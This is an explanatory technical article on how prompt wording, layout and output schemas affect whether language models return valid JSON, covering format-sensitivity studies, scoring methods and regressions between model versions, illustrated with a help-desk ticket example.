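# How Prompt Wording and Output Schemas Affect Whether Language Models Return the Requested Format

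## What a prompt, an output template and a schema are, and how compliance is scored

A large language model generates text in response to text. Developers build these models into programs that use the reply, for example by storing it in a database, filling in a form or passing it to another model. Such programs need the reply in a fixed format, often JSON, a plain-text notation that stores data as named fields with values. If the model writes "Sure! Here it is:" before the requested record, a person can ignore the extra words, but a parser, the part of a program that turns JSON text into data, fails at the first letter of "Sure".

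A prompt is the text a developer sends to the model. Whether the reply has the right format depends on both the prompt and the model, and vendors decide how long a model stays available. OpenAI's list of retirements says GPT-5 will shut down on December 11, 2026, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on January 14, 2027. OpenAI gave notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on October 14, three months ahead, although the same page sets a minimum of six months for generally available models unless safety or compliance concerns require less. OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* guide recommends tying a program to one dated snapshot of a model, because even snapshots from the same family can give different results. When that snapshot retires, the developer has to move the prompt to a new model, which may cause regressions, meaning cases that used to pass but now fail.

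### How a request reaches the model

Most requests combine a system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, with a user message, which holds the material for that particular request. OpenAI calls the system prompt a "developer message" and compares it to a function definition in a programming language, with user messages as the function's arguments.

The model receives these as a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that chat models, like all models of this type, work by continuing such a sequence. Each chat model comes with a chat template, which writes all the messages into one sequence and inserts control tokens to mark where each message starts and who wrote it. The sequence normally ends with a marker that opens the model's own turn. Without it, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering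 it.

Chat models built on the same base model can use different templates. In Hugging Face's example of two models built on Mistral-7B, one template encloses each user message in a pair of instruction markers, while the other puts a role marker before every message. Either model would do drastically worse with the wrong markers. On a hosted service, the provider assembles the prompt, and the order of its parts can change between model versions. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, the request's top-level instructions come after the input from that version on. A developer who changes only the model name may therefore send the model a prompt in a different order.

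### The ticket example

Suppose a company wants to turn each message to its IT help desk into a record with three fields. Its system prompt reads:

```
Read the support message. Record who sent it, what kind of
problem it reports and how urgent it is. Priority is "high"
whenever the sender has a deadline the same day.
```

Reply with one JSON object that fits the schema below.
Send the JSON alone, without a code fence or any comment.
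```

The user message is an email from Dana Ruiz in Finance, who says that the payroll site has rejected her password since eight this morning and that she has to submit everyone's hours by five today.

The first paragraph of the system prompt contains the intent instructions, which state the task and what a good answer must do. The second contains the output template, which shows or describes the form the reply must take. Either can fail without the other. If the company deleted the sentence about same-day deadlines, every reply could still parse even though some of the priorities were wrong. Deleting the sentence about code fences (the triple backticks that models often put around JSON) might leave the priorities correct but cause the parser to reject every reply. The instructions and template can also go in separate messages. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (Verma, 2026) puts the output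 template in the system prompt, with the line "Return ONLY the JSON — no markdown code fences, no prose, no explanation", and states the task in the user message.

At the end of the company's system prompt comes the schema, a machine-readable description of the fields, types and limits that a reply must satisfy:

```
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "requester": {"type": "string"},
    "category": {"enum": ["access", "hardware", "software"]},
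    "priority": {"enum": ["low", "medium", "high"]}
  },
  "required": ["requester", "category", "priority"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

Here "enum" lists the values a field may take, "required" names the fields that must appear, and the last line rules out extra fields. The schema does not connect "high" to Dana's deadline. That rule exists only in the intent instructions, so a record with "low" also satisfies the schema. Some formal rules do not fit in a schema either. Verma's records had to include a count equal to the length of a list, and code had to check the match after the reply arrived.

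### Ways of obtaining the format

A developer has several methods to choose from:

- Asking in the prompt means describing the form in words or printing the schema, as the company does; if a program then checks the reply against the schema, this is prompt-only enforcement.
- Showing an example means including one or more sample inputs with the output the developer wants for each.
- JSON mode is a setting on the request that yields valid JSON of any shape.
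- With a provider-enforced schema, the developer sends the schema in its own field of the request and the provider holds the reply to it.
- Constrained decoding, which providers use for this purpose and which developers can also run on their own models, blocks at each step of generation every token that would break the required form.

Developers can combine these methods. In *LLMStructBench*, Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner (2026) used 22 open models and GPT-4o to convert emails, including support tickets, into JSON. They compared five set-ups that differed in whether the request set a format option (to plain JSON or to a full schema) and whether the prompt also included the schema and an example. A developer who controls the token sequence can also write the first characters of the reply, such as an opening brace and a field name, and let the model continue.

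JSON mode and enforced schemas are easy to confuse. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024), which announced the enforced version, states that the older JSON mode did not guarantee output that fit a particular schema. OpenAI's current guide, *Structured outputs*, makes the same distinction. In its sample request, the system prompt only asks the model to extract the event information, and the schema is sent separately. Google's *Structured outputs* describes the same arrangement for Gemini models.

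The schema and the prompt are not completely separate. According to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, the provider automatically adds a system prompt that explains the expected format, so the model still gets written format instructions, though the developer did not write them.

OpenAI and Anthropic both warn that, even with enforcement, a reply may not match the schema if the model refuses or reaches its length limit. Anthropic adds that the capitalization of listed values can differ, so "Password reset" might come back as "Password Reset". Its service also does not enforce minimum or maximum text lengths. Most of its software kits move these limits into the field's description as a written request to the model.

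### Scoring four replies

Four replies to Dana's email show what the scores measure. The first is correct:

```
{"requester": "Dana Ruiz", "category": "access", "priority": "high"}
```

The second has the same content inside a code fence:

    ```json
    {"requester": "Dana Ruiz", "category": "access", "priority": "high"}
    ```

The third has a wrong value:

```
{"requester": "Dana Ruiz", "category": "access", "priority": "low"}
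```

The fourth is a copy of the schema, which begins:

```
{"type": "object", "properties": {"requester": {"type": "string"}, ...
```

Under strict scoring, a reply fails if it departs from the requested form in any way. Loose scoring first removes surface faults on a list fixed in advance, here only the code fence, and then applies the same schema. Content accuracy is the share of replies with correct values, whatever their form.

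| Reply | Strict validity | Loose validity | Content accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | pass | pass | pass |
| Correct, in a code fence | fail | pass | pass |
| Valid, wrong priority | pass | pass | fail |
| Copy of the schema | fail | fail | fail |
| Share that pass | 50% | 75% | 50% |

The valid-output rate is the share of replies that parse and satisfy the schema. For these four replies, it is 50% or 75%, depending on the scoring. Content accuracy is also 50%, but the two accurate replies are not the same two that are strictly valid. Only the first reply is both. The third is probably the most worrying, because it sends Dana's ticket to the bottom of the queue without any sign of a problem in the log, whereas the fenced reply and the copied schema raise errors that a program can catch.

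The copied schema is valid JSON, so JSON mode would not rule it out. Verma saw this often enough with GPT-4o to name it "schema mirroring".

Removing the code fence around a reply does not always make the reply valid. Verma tested nine OpenAI and Anthropic models, using only the prompt to enforce the format, and collected 681 fenced replies that failed. Of these, 48.0% passed once the fence was removed. The rest broke another rule, usually a length limit. Across all first attempts, 75.7% of outputs were valid under strict scoring and 85.8% under loose scoring. Verma did not score content, so these rates do not measure how many answers were right.

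Content accuracy also needs a unit, either the field or the record. The third reply gets two of three fields right, so it scores 67% by field and zero by record. Tenckhoff and colleagues score both ways. Their field score gives partial credit for near misses, such as a slightly misspelled name, and counts values three times as heavily as field names. Their record score multiplies the share of completely correct replies by one minus the share of outright failures (empty, unparsable or fatally off the schema). With the backtick fences removed, the four ticket replies score 2/4 × (1 − 1/4) = 0.375. If the fenced reply counts as a failure, they score 1/4 × (1 − 2/4) = 0.125, a third as much.

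Suppose the company added a free-text summary field. "Login problem" would be valid and accurate, and so would a forty-word summary that explains the payroll deadline, but the longer summary has greater content richness. Content richness is the amount, detail and variety of relevant content, by a stated measure. Controllability, a broader term, is how reliably a developer's instructions determine both the form and the content of the output.

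### Several calls in a row, and retries

Many programs call a model more than once per task. The help desk might use one call to make the record, a second to gather facts about the problem and a third to draft an answer, each with its own schema. If each call returns valid output with probability *p*, and the calls are independent, all three return valid output with probability *p*³. That is about 86% when *p* is 95%, and about 73% when *p* is 90%.

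Retries raise the pipeline's success rate. If the program allows up to *r* retries per call, a call fails only when all *r* + 1 attempts fail, so it succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*r*+1). With *p* at 90% and one retry, each call succeeds 99% of the time and the pipeline succeeds 97% of the time.

This arithmetic assumes that every attempt has the same chance of passing and that no outcome affects another. We can check it against Verma's data, where each task took three calls with up to three retries per call. Of 2,896 first attempts, 2,192 passed, which is the 75.7% given above. At that rate, the formula predicts that 43% of pipelines finish without any retry and 99.0% finish with retries. That would leave about 10 of the 973 runs incomplete, but 25 actually were.

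Claude Haiku 4.5 accounts for 24 of those 25. All 475 of its first attempts were in a code fence, so none passed. The other eight models together passed 90.5% of the time, which would give a pipeline rate of 74% without retries, so the pooled 43% describes neither group. Pass rates also differ between calls within one model. GPT-4o's first-attempt rates on the three calls were 84%, 100% and 59%. Multiplying these rates gives 49%, while cubing their average gives 53%.

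The result of a retry also depended on what came before it. Haiku failed all 475 first attempts, so by the formula it should never have recovered. But the program sent the validation error back with each retry, and 240 of the 475 second attempts passed. In the 24 calls that used up all their attempts, the same field was too long every time. This was not visible at first because the parser rejected the backticks of the code fence, and its error message did not mention length. In 23 of the 24 calls, the length limit first appeared in an error message when only one attempt was left. Retrying does little against a fault that the model repeats, and failed attempts still cost money. Haiku needed 9.36 attempts per completed run, but three would have been enough if every reply had been valid.

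## Experiments that change only the wording or layout of a prompt

To find out how much wording and layout matter, researchers keep the model, the task and the test questions fixed and rewrite the prompt without changing its meaning. They may paraphrase the instructions, replace a colon with a dash, turn a paragraph into a Markdown list (Markdown is a plain-text notation for headings, bullets and tables) or reorder the parts. Any difference in the results then comes from the prompt or, if the model picks its tokens at random, from chance. Researchers need a separate kind of experiment to learn how a prompt will do on the next version of the model.

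Most of these studies score content accuracy on multiple-choice or other short-answer questions. They show how much layout affects the answer, but give only indirect evidence of its effect on how often a program that needs JSON gets valid output.

### Measuring the spread

Suppose the help-desk company writes its system prompt in four layouts and tests each on the same 200 emails. Content accuracy is 90%, 88%, 86% and 64%. The spread, which is the best score minus the worst, is 26 points. The standard deviation, which measures how far scores typically lie from their mean, is about 10 points. Without the fourth layout the spread would be only 4 points, so a large spread may come from a single bad layout. Testing more layouts can widen the spread but never narrow it, so a spread over 30 layouts is hard to compare with one over 10.

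Spread can also hide changes. If two layouts each get 80% of the emails right but fail on entirely different ones, the spread is zero, yet 40% of the emails come out right under only one layout.

### Early results

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) introduced FormatSpread, a method that measures how much a model's accuracy varies with formatting choices that don't affect meaning, such as separators, capital letters and spaces. The largest gap they found was 76 accuracy points, for the open model Llama 2 13B, according to Sadrieh's (2026) review of this early work in the master's thesis *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*. A developer at the time would usually have seen a much smaller gap. Sclar and colleagues argued that researchers should test a model on several plausible formats, because the choice of format alone could produce differences that people credit to a better method.

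He et al. (2024) varied the markup of the whole prompt, giving GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same prompts in plain text, Markdown, JSON and YAML (another notation for named fields). JSON here was the format of the prompt, not the reply. According to Eliav (2026), *Prompt Design at Scale*, no format was best in every case, and prompt format affected GPT-4 less than GPT-3.5 but still affected it.

Mizrahi and colleagues (2024) tested paraphrased instructions on 20 models and 39 tasks, with more than 6.5 million test instances. Sadrieh reports that the rewording changed both the models' scores and their ranking.

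### Separators and punctuation

Many prompts show the model a few solved examples before the real question. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, changed only the character between those examples. They tried 30 characters on three multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, which covers academic subjects, ARC-Challenge, which covers school science, and CommonsenseQA. These are the spreads in accuracy points:

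| Model | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.3 | 5.8 | 29.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.1 | 2.6 | 40.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 23.5 | 1.8 | 5.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 29.4 | 10.5 | 16.4 |

Sensitivity to the separator depends at least as much on the benchmark as on the model. Qwen looks sensitive on MMLU and almost unaffected on ARC-Challenge. Su and colleagues write that changing the separator can make any model rank first. Their MMLU averages support this for Qwen and Gemma, but not for Llama 8B, which never ranks first among the three smaller models when all three get the same separator.

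GPT-4o had a spread of 45.6 points on MMLU, the largest of all. Two separators, the question mark (33.0% correct) and the colon (48.9%), accounted for most of it; the spread over the other 28 was 17.6 points. GPT-4o was also scored differently from the open models. OpenAI's service did not supply the probabilities that Su and colleagues used for those models, so they had GPT-4o write out its answer and used a text pattern to find the letter. Their first pattern did not read the replies correctly, and they had to write another. Some of the lost points may therefore be correct answers that the pattern missed.

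These prompts were also rather odd because only the chosen character separated the examples, with no added line break. Few developers would separate examples with just a question mark.

Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025), in *When Punctuation Matters*, tested more ordinary changes in format. They built formats from six components, including the capitalization of labels, the mark after a label and the style of the option letters. One format might begin "Question:" and list its options as "A)" and "B)", while another begins "QUESTION-" and numbers them. They tested eight open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters on 52 classification and multiple-choice tasks, using up to 1,000 examples per task and, in the main comparison, ten formats. Every prompt included two solved examples in the same format as the question.

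On ten of these tasks, the average spread was 16.1 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 19.0 for Qwen 2.5 7B. For two much larger models, it was 4.5 points (DeepSeek V3) and 3.2 points (GPT-4.1), although for both the spread reached 8 to 10 points on some tasks. A developer choosing between two sensible layouts for a large model will probably see a difference of a few points.

### Many rules, long documents

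Real system prompts often contain many instructions. Eliav gave five models between 10 and 160 rules at once and asked for a short essay. Five rules stayed the same: a word-count range, a paragraph count, a first word, a closing sentence and a ban on exclamation marks. The others required or forbade particular words. Code checked every rule, so this experiment measures compliance with form more directly than the multiple-choice studies do. Each model wrote 960 essays, with the rules presented as Markdown, plain text, prose or a table, in either the system prompt or the user message.

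The share of essays that satisfied every rule fell quickly:

| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% |

Some of this follows from the same arithmetic as for several calls in a row. A model that keeps each rule 97% of the time would keep all of ten rules 74% of the time and all of eighty 9% of the time. But the models did worse than the arithmetic predicts. At the rate Sonnet 5 achieved with ten rules, about 77% of its forty-rule essays should have been perfect, but only 23.8% were. The added rules were also easier on average than the five fixed ones, so having more rules appears to have made each one harder to keep.

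Layout mattered much less than the number of rules. The difference in rules kept between Markdown and plain text was usually one or two points, and neither format was consistently better. Qwen 35B did better with plain text at five of the six rule counts, by 4.8 points at 160 rules. The placement of the rules had somewhat larger effects, but their direction varied by model. At 160 rules, moving the rules from the system prompt to the user message raised Haiku's score by 6.6 points and Qwen 35B's by 5.1, lowered Gemini's by 8.7 and Qwen 27B's by 1.8, and made no clear difference to Sonnet's.

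Gemini had a severe problem with one layout. When 40 rules were written as prose, its rate of following them was 18.1 points lower than when the same rules were in plain text, while the other four models' rates differed by no more than a point. Averaging the five models would have hidden this drop. Many of the failed replies contained no essay, only the end of what looked like the model's private check of the rules, and a program would have received that fragment instead of the answer.

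Eliav's second experiment varied the layout of reference material. He generated a fictional encyclopedia, so that no model could know the facts from training, and asked questions about passages of 2,000 to 512,000 tokens. Up to 64,000 tokens, every model answered 98% to 100% of the recall questions correctly in every layout. Near the limits of what a model could handle, accuracy differed between layouts. At 128,000 tokens, Haiku answered 38.3% correctly from plain text and 81.7% to 86.7% from the other three layouts, even though plain text was the shortest. At 512,000 tokens, Sonnet did best with plain text (86.7%) and worst with Markdown and prose (both 66.7%). Three quarters of its wrong answers in Markdown were statements that it had too little information, so the layout partly affected whether the model answered at all.

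Each of these percentages comes from 20 questions asked three times, so small differences mean little. The 48-point gap for Haiku is too large to dismiss as an effect of the small sample, but it is not a reason to avoid plain text with another model.

### Changing the order of the steps

*RIFT* (Jaffe, Reicin and Choi, 2026) changed the order in which a model had to work through a list of questions. Each prompt contained 10 to 300 questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and each question ended with an instruction naming the next one to answer. In the linear version, the instructions followed numerical order. In the jumping version, each question pointed a fixed number of places ahead, wrapping round at the end of the list. With five questions and a jump of two, the order is 1, 3, 5, 2, 4. The path visits every question exactly once if the jump length and the number of questions share no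 factor above one.

Six open models each received 10,000 linear and 10,000 jumping prompts. As a baseline, they also answered the questions one at a time.

| Model | One at a time | Linear | Jumping |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 84.8% | 55.1% | 13.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.3% | 17.8% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning | 80.5% | 51.9% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3 30B, standard | 75.3% | 40.0% | 2.4% |
| Qwen3 4B, reasoning | 67.1% | 34.4% | 8.3% |
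| Qwen3 4B, standard | 55.7% | 27.2% | 1.8% |

The models could answer many more of the questions than they got right. Between 33% and 60% of the wrong answers, depending on the model, were correct answers to a different question in the prompt. In the jumping version, nearly all correct answers came within about the first 20 steps. After that, models lost their place, looped or stopped early.

The output template probably made this worse. It asked for a comma-separated list without question numbers, so when a model skipped one question, every later answer moved up a place and was counted as wrong. If the template had asked for question numbers, many of those answers could have been matched to the right question.

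Jumping also requires the model to find each next question and track where it has been, so RIFT is a weaker test of layout alone than the separator experiments. The result still matters for prompts that send the model back and forth, such as "if the sender has a deadline, apply rule 14, then return to rule 3".

### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the measured sensitivity comes from how researchers score answers. A rigid scorer may mark a correct answer wrong because it is in an unexpected form. For example, if option B is photosynthesis, and one prompt produces "B" while another produces "The answer is photosynthesis", the score changes even though both answers are correct.

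One study tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates and two scoring methods. For multiple-choice questions, the conventional method took the option to which the model gave the highest probability. In the other method, a second language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, read the whole reply and judged whether it meant the same as the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, Gemma 2's accuracy under conventional scoring ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates. The standard deviation was 28 points with conventional scoring and half a point with the judge.

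The ranking of the models also became more consistent across templates. Hua and colleagues measured this with a correlation that equals 1 when the models rank in the same order under every template. For the four open models, it rose from 0.30 to 0.92 on ARC-Challenge, but only from 0.15 to 0.50 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The study's headline figure for GPQA is 0.90, but that includes three commercial models that the conventional scorer did not cover, so it can't be compared directly with the 0.15.

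The instability came from crude scoring rules, so a judge is not always necessary. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the conventional scorer used software that recognizes equivalent expressions, and its results were as stable as the judge's.

The objection explains much of the older evidence, and perhaps some of GPT-4o's 45.6 points. It cannot explain the results in RIFT, because RIFT also used a language model as judge, and that judge agreed with people on 98 of 100 sampled answers.

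Hua and colleagues also ran a human check in which, for each benchmark, people marked one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. On 73% of the questions the verdict was the same every time, which they present as evidence of stability. But on the other 27%, at least one template changed a right answer to a wrong one or the reverse. Random sampling does not account for this, because the models always chose their most probable token. On ARC-Challenge, 14% of the sampled questions changed verdict, but Gemma's overall accuracy hardly moved because the gains and losses cancelled out, as in the example of two layouts that fail on different emails.

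Sadrieh reached a similar conclusion with four models from two families. On average, 54% of the variability in individual results came from the interaction between the phrasing and the example. A given phrasing was rarely the best or the worst for every example. This matters to someone like Dana, whose ticket can go to the wrong queue even when the company's average stays the same.

The studies disagree about which scoring method is less stable. Seleznyov and colleagues found that results varied less when they picked the most probable option than when they let the model write an answer and required an exact match. For Gemma 2 9B, the standard deviation across formats was about 1.5 points with the first method and 16 with the second. Hua and colleagues got 28 points for the same model with the first method. The difference may be due to the two solved examples in Seleznyov and colleagues' prompts,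 which showed the model the expected form of answer.

The objection is weaker when a program parses the reply, because the parser is itself a rigid scorer. The company then has to deal with the failures that Hua and colleagues call an artefact of evaluation.

### Why equivalent prompts can give different outputs

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, offer a mathematical account. A model converts a prompt into a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, and changes that list at each layer before it predicts the next token. **h**₀ is the hidden state of one prompt, **h**₁ is that of a paraphrase, and Δ**h** is the difference between them. π(*y* | **h**) is the probability the model gives to a token *y*, such as the letter of the correct option.

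A first-order Taylor expansion estimates how much a function changes over a short distance from its slope at the starting point. Applied to the model, it gives

log π(*y* | **h**₁) − log π(*y* | **h**₀) ≈ ∇log π(*y* | **h**₀) · Δ**h**

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, which records how strongly the log probability responds to a small change in each number of the hidden state. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a product of this kind cannot exceed the lengths of its two parts multiplied together, so

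|change in log probability| ≤ ‖gradient‖ × ‖Δ**h**‖

If either length is close to zero, the two prompts must give *y* nearly the same probability. With a gradient of length 0.05 and hidden states 2 units apart, the limit is 0.1, so the probability can change by a factor of at most e^0.1, about 1.1. If the states are 70 units apart, the limit is 3.5 and the factor can be as high as 33.

Liu and Chu measured both lengths in 11 models with at most 4 billion parameters each. In Llama 3.2 3B, the gradient shrank in the later layers, but the distance between equivalent prompts grew from near zero to about 70, and the limit grew with it. An image classifier they trained for comparison mostly moved pictures of the same class closer together until its final stage, but the language models did not do this with prompts of the same meaning. Typing errors usually moved the hidden state furthest, followed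 by changes to spacing, case and punctuation, and then by paraphrases.

This explanation has two weaknesses. First, a first-order expansion is reliable only over short distances, and a distance of 70 may well be too long. If so, the terms it leaves out could be large and the limit would no longer hold. Second, a large change may not occur even when the limit is high, because the difference between two hidden states may lie in a direction that hardly affects the answer.

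To test for a causal link, Liu and Chu copied the hidden state of one prompt into the model's run on another and let the model continue. For Qwen1.5 4B, copying the state a quarter of the way through the layers reduced the average difference in log probability from 2.49 to 1.66, and copying it at three quarters reduced the difference to 0.73. This shows that the differences pass through the hidden states. But copying the state should bring the outputs closer under almost any theory, so the test does little to support the Taylor expansion in particular.

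Su and colleagues looked for a more specific cause. When Llama 3.1 8B had to look up a word in a list, its accuracy ranged from 0% to 95% depending on the separator between entries. Replacing a space with a line break increased the model's attention score for the relevant entry, a measure of how much that entry influenced the output, by 25%. A familiar separator may help the model identify where one entry ends and the next begins.

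### Whether more capable models are less sensitive

Leading models are less sensitive to prompt wording and layout on short tasks, but size alone does not explain the difference. Cao and colleagues (2024), as reported by Sadrieh, found that the standard deviation across prompts rose slightly, from 13.3 points for Llama 2 7B to 15.6 for Llama 2 70B. From Llama 3.1 8B to 70B, the spread across separators fell on two benchmarks and rose by 11 points on the third.

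The contrast between small open models and the leading models of 2025 is much clearer. In Seleznyov and colleagues' ten-task comparison, GPT-4.1 was only slightly more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B (62.4% versus 60.5%), but Qwen's spread was six times as large. The experiment cannot separate the effects of size and training, because the two models differ in both.

In the 2026 results, layout made a large difference when the prompt held dozens of rules or hundreds of thousands of tokens, but Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash read short reference texts almost perfectly in any layout. In RIFT, training for reasoning helped more than size did. On jumping prompts, the 4B Qwen model with such training scored 8.3% and the standard 30B model scored 2.4%, though both scores were too low for the models to be usable on these prompts.

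### Remedies that researchers have tested

The simplest remedy is to explain the layout to the model. Su and colleagues added one line that named the character separating the examples, and average accuracy rose for all three models they tried on all three benchmarks. Qwen gained 14.2 points on MMLU, and Llama 8B gained 27.9 on CommonsenseQA. But the spread in accuracy across separators narrowed in only five of the nine cases and widened in the other four. For Llama 8B on CommonsenseQA, it grew from 29 points to 46. Su and colleagues also recommend the line break and the exclamation mark as separators, but for GPT-4o both scored below average, and the exclamation mark was third from the bottom.

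Clearer wording may also help. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues analyzed 132,000 prompt variants and found that higher average performance was associated with lower variance. They attribute this to prompts that use terms from the relevant field and state explicitly what to do. Part of the association may be arithmetic, because scores that average close to 100% have little room to vary.

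Other remedies correct the model's probabilities. In batch calibration, a program runs a batch of inputs, calculates how strongly the model favors each label on average and subtracts that. If one layout makes the model favor "high" for every ticket, the correction removes that bias. Seleznyov and colleagues found that batch calibration significantly reduced the spread in six of eight models and raised accuracy in all eight, with little extra computation. But the method assumes that the labels are about equally common. When they made one label account for 90% of the cases, its performance fell more than that of any other method. A help desk where most tickets really are urgent would have this problem.

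A program can also ask the same question in several formats and combine the results. Averaging the probabilities reduced the spread in four of the eight models but lowered accuracy, because one bad format could outweigh the others. For example, if two formats give the right label a probability of 60% and a third gives it 1%, the average is about 40%, so with only two labels the wrong one wins. A majority vote would pick the right one. Voting cut the average spread from 3.2 to 1.8 points for GPT-4.1 and from 4.5 to 2.8 for DeepSeek V3, with no loss of accuracy. Voting also works on hosted models that do not return probabilities, but every extra format is another call to pay for. The company could use it for its category and priority fields, but not for a free-text summary, where no two replies would be the same.

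Simple attempts to reduce the spread by training a model on many formats have had disappointing results. Seleznyov and colleagues fine-tuned their models on varied formats with LoRA, a method that adjusts only a small set of added weights. Accuracy rose, but the spread fell significantly in only one of eight models. Su and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B with random separators, and its spread on MMLU was 2.2 points, compared with 1.2 for a copy with ordinary fine-tuning. Both spreads are far smaller than the 16 to 29 points of the other open models. Since Su and colleagues give no score for the 3B model before fine-tuning, it is unclear whether the small spreads are due to the training or to the model itself.

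Sadrieh identifies one reason such training may fall short. Each phrasing of a task produces its own gradient, a set of proposed changes to the model's weights. For 57% of the weights, at least two phrasings produced changes in opposite directions, and averaging them cancelled about a fifth of the total change. His remedy, adapted from methods for merging separately trained models, drops some of the proposed changes, finds the prevailing direction for each weight and averages only the changes in that direction. If three phrasings produce changes of +0.4, +0.2 and −0.3, ordinary averaging gives +0.1, and this method gives +0.3.

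This training method nearly halved the variance on individual examples in models where he updated all the weights, with little loss of accuracy. The other training methods he compared improved accuracy but did not reliably reduce that variance. A company that rents its model from a provider cannot train it this way, so its remaining options are to change the wording of the prompt or use voting.

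## The same prompt run on successive model versions

A developer whose model is about to be retired needs to know which cases the existing prompt will get wrong on the replacement. The most direct test is to run the same prompts on both versions, changing only the model identifier (the name in the request that selects the model), and count the items that change from wrong to right and from right to wrong. This test doesn't show whether rewriting the prompt would fix the new errors, so a few researchers vary both the prompt and the version.

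Changing only the model identifier is not always possible. *When the Model Retires* (2026), which examined migrations in open-source programs, found replacement models that reject settings the old model accepted, such as a non-default temperature (which controls how randomly a model picks its tokens). A model's behavior can also change while its identifier stays the same. In March 2026, Simpson, Kozak and Doake asked Claude Opus 4.6 to decide 68 cases under an invented spacecraft-certification law (*Confidently Wrong*, 2026). It got seven wrong, the same seven in all ten repeat runs. In April, under the same model name, it got only one wrong.

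### Gains, losses and noise

Suppose the help-desk company runs its prompt on 1,000 old emails with both versions of its model and checks every record:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 700 | 100 |
| Old version wrong | 120 | 80 |

Content accuracy rises from 80% to 82% because 120 emails that used to produce a wrong record now produce a correct one, while 100 change from correct to wrong. Accuracy would rise by the same amount if 20 emails improved and none got worse, so the averages alone don't show whether the upgrade is safe.

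Researchers express the loss in two ways that are easy to confuse. The 100 lost emails are 10% of all emails, but 12.5% of the 800 that the old version got right. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, use the second figure, which they call the negative flip rate:

negative flip rate = Pr(new version wrong | old version right)

Running each email once per version gives a poor estimate of either figure. Suppose both versions get the priority right half the time on 200 of the emails. In a single run of each version, about 50 of these emails will go from right to wrong by chance and another 50 from wrong to right, and the company would count these as real losses and gains. It would also miss real losses. If an email's chance of a correct record falls from 90% to 60%, one run of each version shows a loss only 36% of the time (0.9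 × 0.4).

Single runs at temperature zero, where the model always picks its most probable token, do not reliably show which answers changed between versions. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) ran 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times each on Llama 3 8B and its successor, Llama 3.1 8B, and compared the results with single runs at temperature zero. The single runs showed a change on 329 questions, but the ten-run comparison found no reliable change on 83 of them. The single runs also missed 179 of the 425 questions that had reliably changed. Llama 3.1 was 1.6 points more accurate on average. It did reliably better on about 11% of the questions and reliably worse on 10%, and in physics it got worse on more questions than it improved on.

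To identify at-risk items in advance, Sheng and Lu tried to predict losses in small open models from several signals, including the model's confidence and how far the two versions' probabilities differed. No signal was best for every task or every update, and the old model's low confidence did not fully account for the losses. A developer who rechecks only items where the old model had low confidence will therefore miss some losses.

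### Three failures that people call misreading

Developers often say that a new model misreads an old prompt. The word covers three different failures, and each needs a different repair.

The model may misunderstand the task and rate how upset Dana sounds, when the company's prompt asks how urgent the problem is. The company would then have to rewrite its intent instructions.

A model may do the task correctly but not return the exact format requested, for example by putting a correct ticket record inside a code fence. In that case, the output template needs revising, or the program could remove the fence.

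The model's default may also change on a point the prompt doesn't cover. For example, the company's prompt doesn't specify how to write the sender's name. If the old version wrote "Dana Ruiz" and the new one writes "Ruiz, Dana (Finance)", both records are accurate and satisfy the schema, but a lookup in the staff directory may fail on the second. The fix is to add a rule for the name format to the prompt, which the old version didn't need.

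An average score cannot distinguish between these. Some of the studies below can, at least in part.

### From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol

In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) compared three OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, between July 30 and August 13, 2026. They used 900 public test items: 500 from SuperGPQA (graduate-level knowledge), 100 from the hard part of Omni-MATH (olympiad mathematics) and all 300 prompts from IFBench (reply constraints that a program can check). They ran each item 50 times on each model, which produced 135,000 replies. All runs used medium reasoning effort.

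Xu and Wu chose these benchmarks because the models passed many items only some of the time. Items that every model always passes show no change between versions. They rejected MMLU-Pro, for example, because only 2 of 30 sampled questions gave any of the three models mixed results. The rates of change they report are therefore probably higher than a developer would see on an easy task.

Xu and Wu counted an item as reliably changed only if it met two conditions. First, the difference in pass rates had to be statistically significant under Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of a difference at least this large if both models had the same pass rate. For an item that passes 45 times out of 50 on the old model and 30 times out of 50 on the new one, that probability is about one in a thousand. Some items will look significant by luck when hundreds are tested, so Xu and Wu applied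 the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which tightens the threshold until only about 5% of the flagged items should be false alarms. Second, the pass rate had to change by at least 20 percentage points. A fall from 45 passes to 40 out of 50 would meet neither condition.

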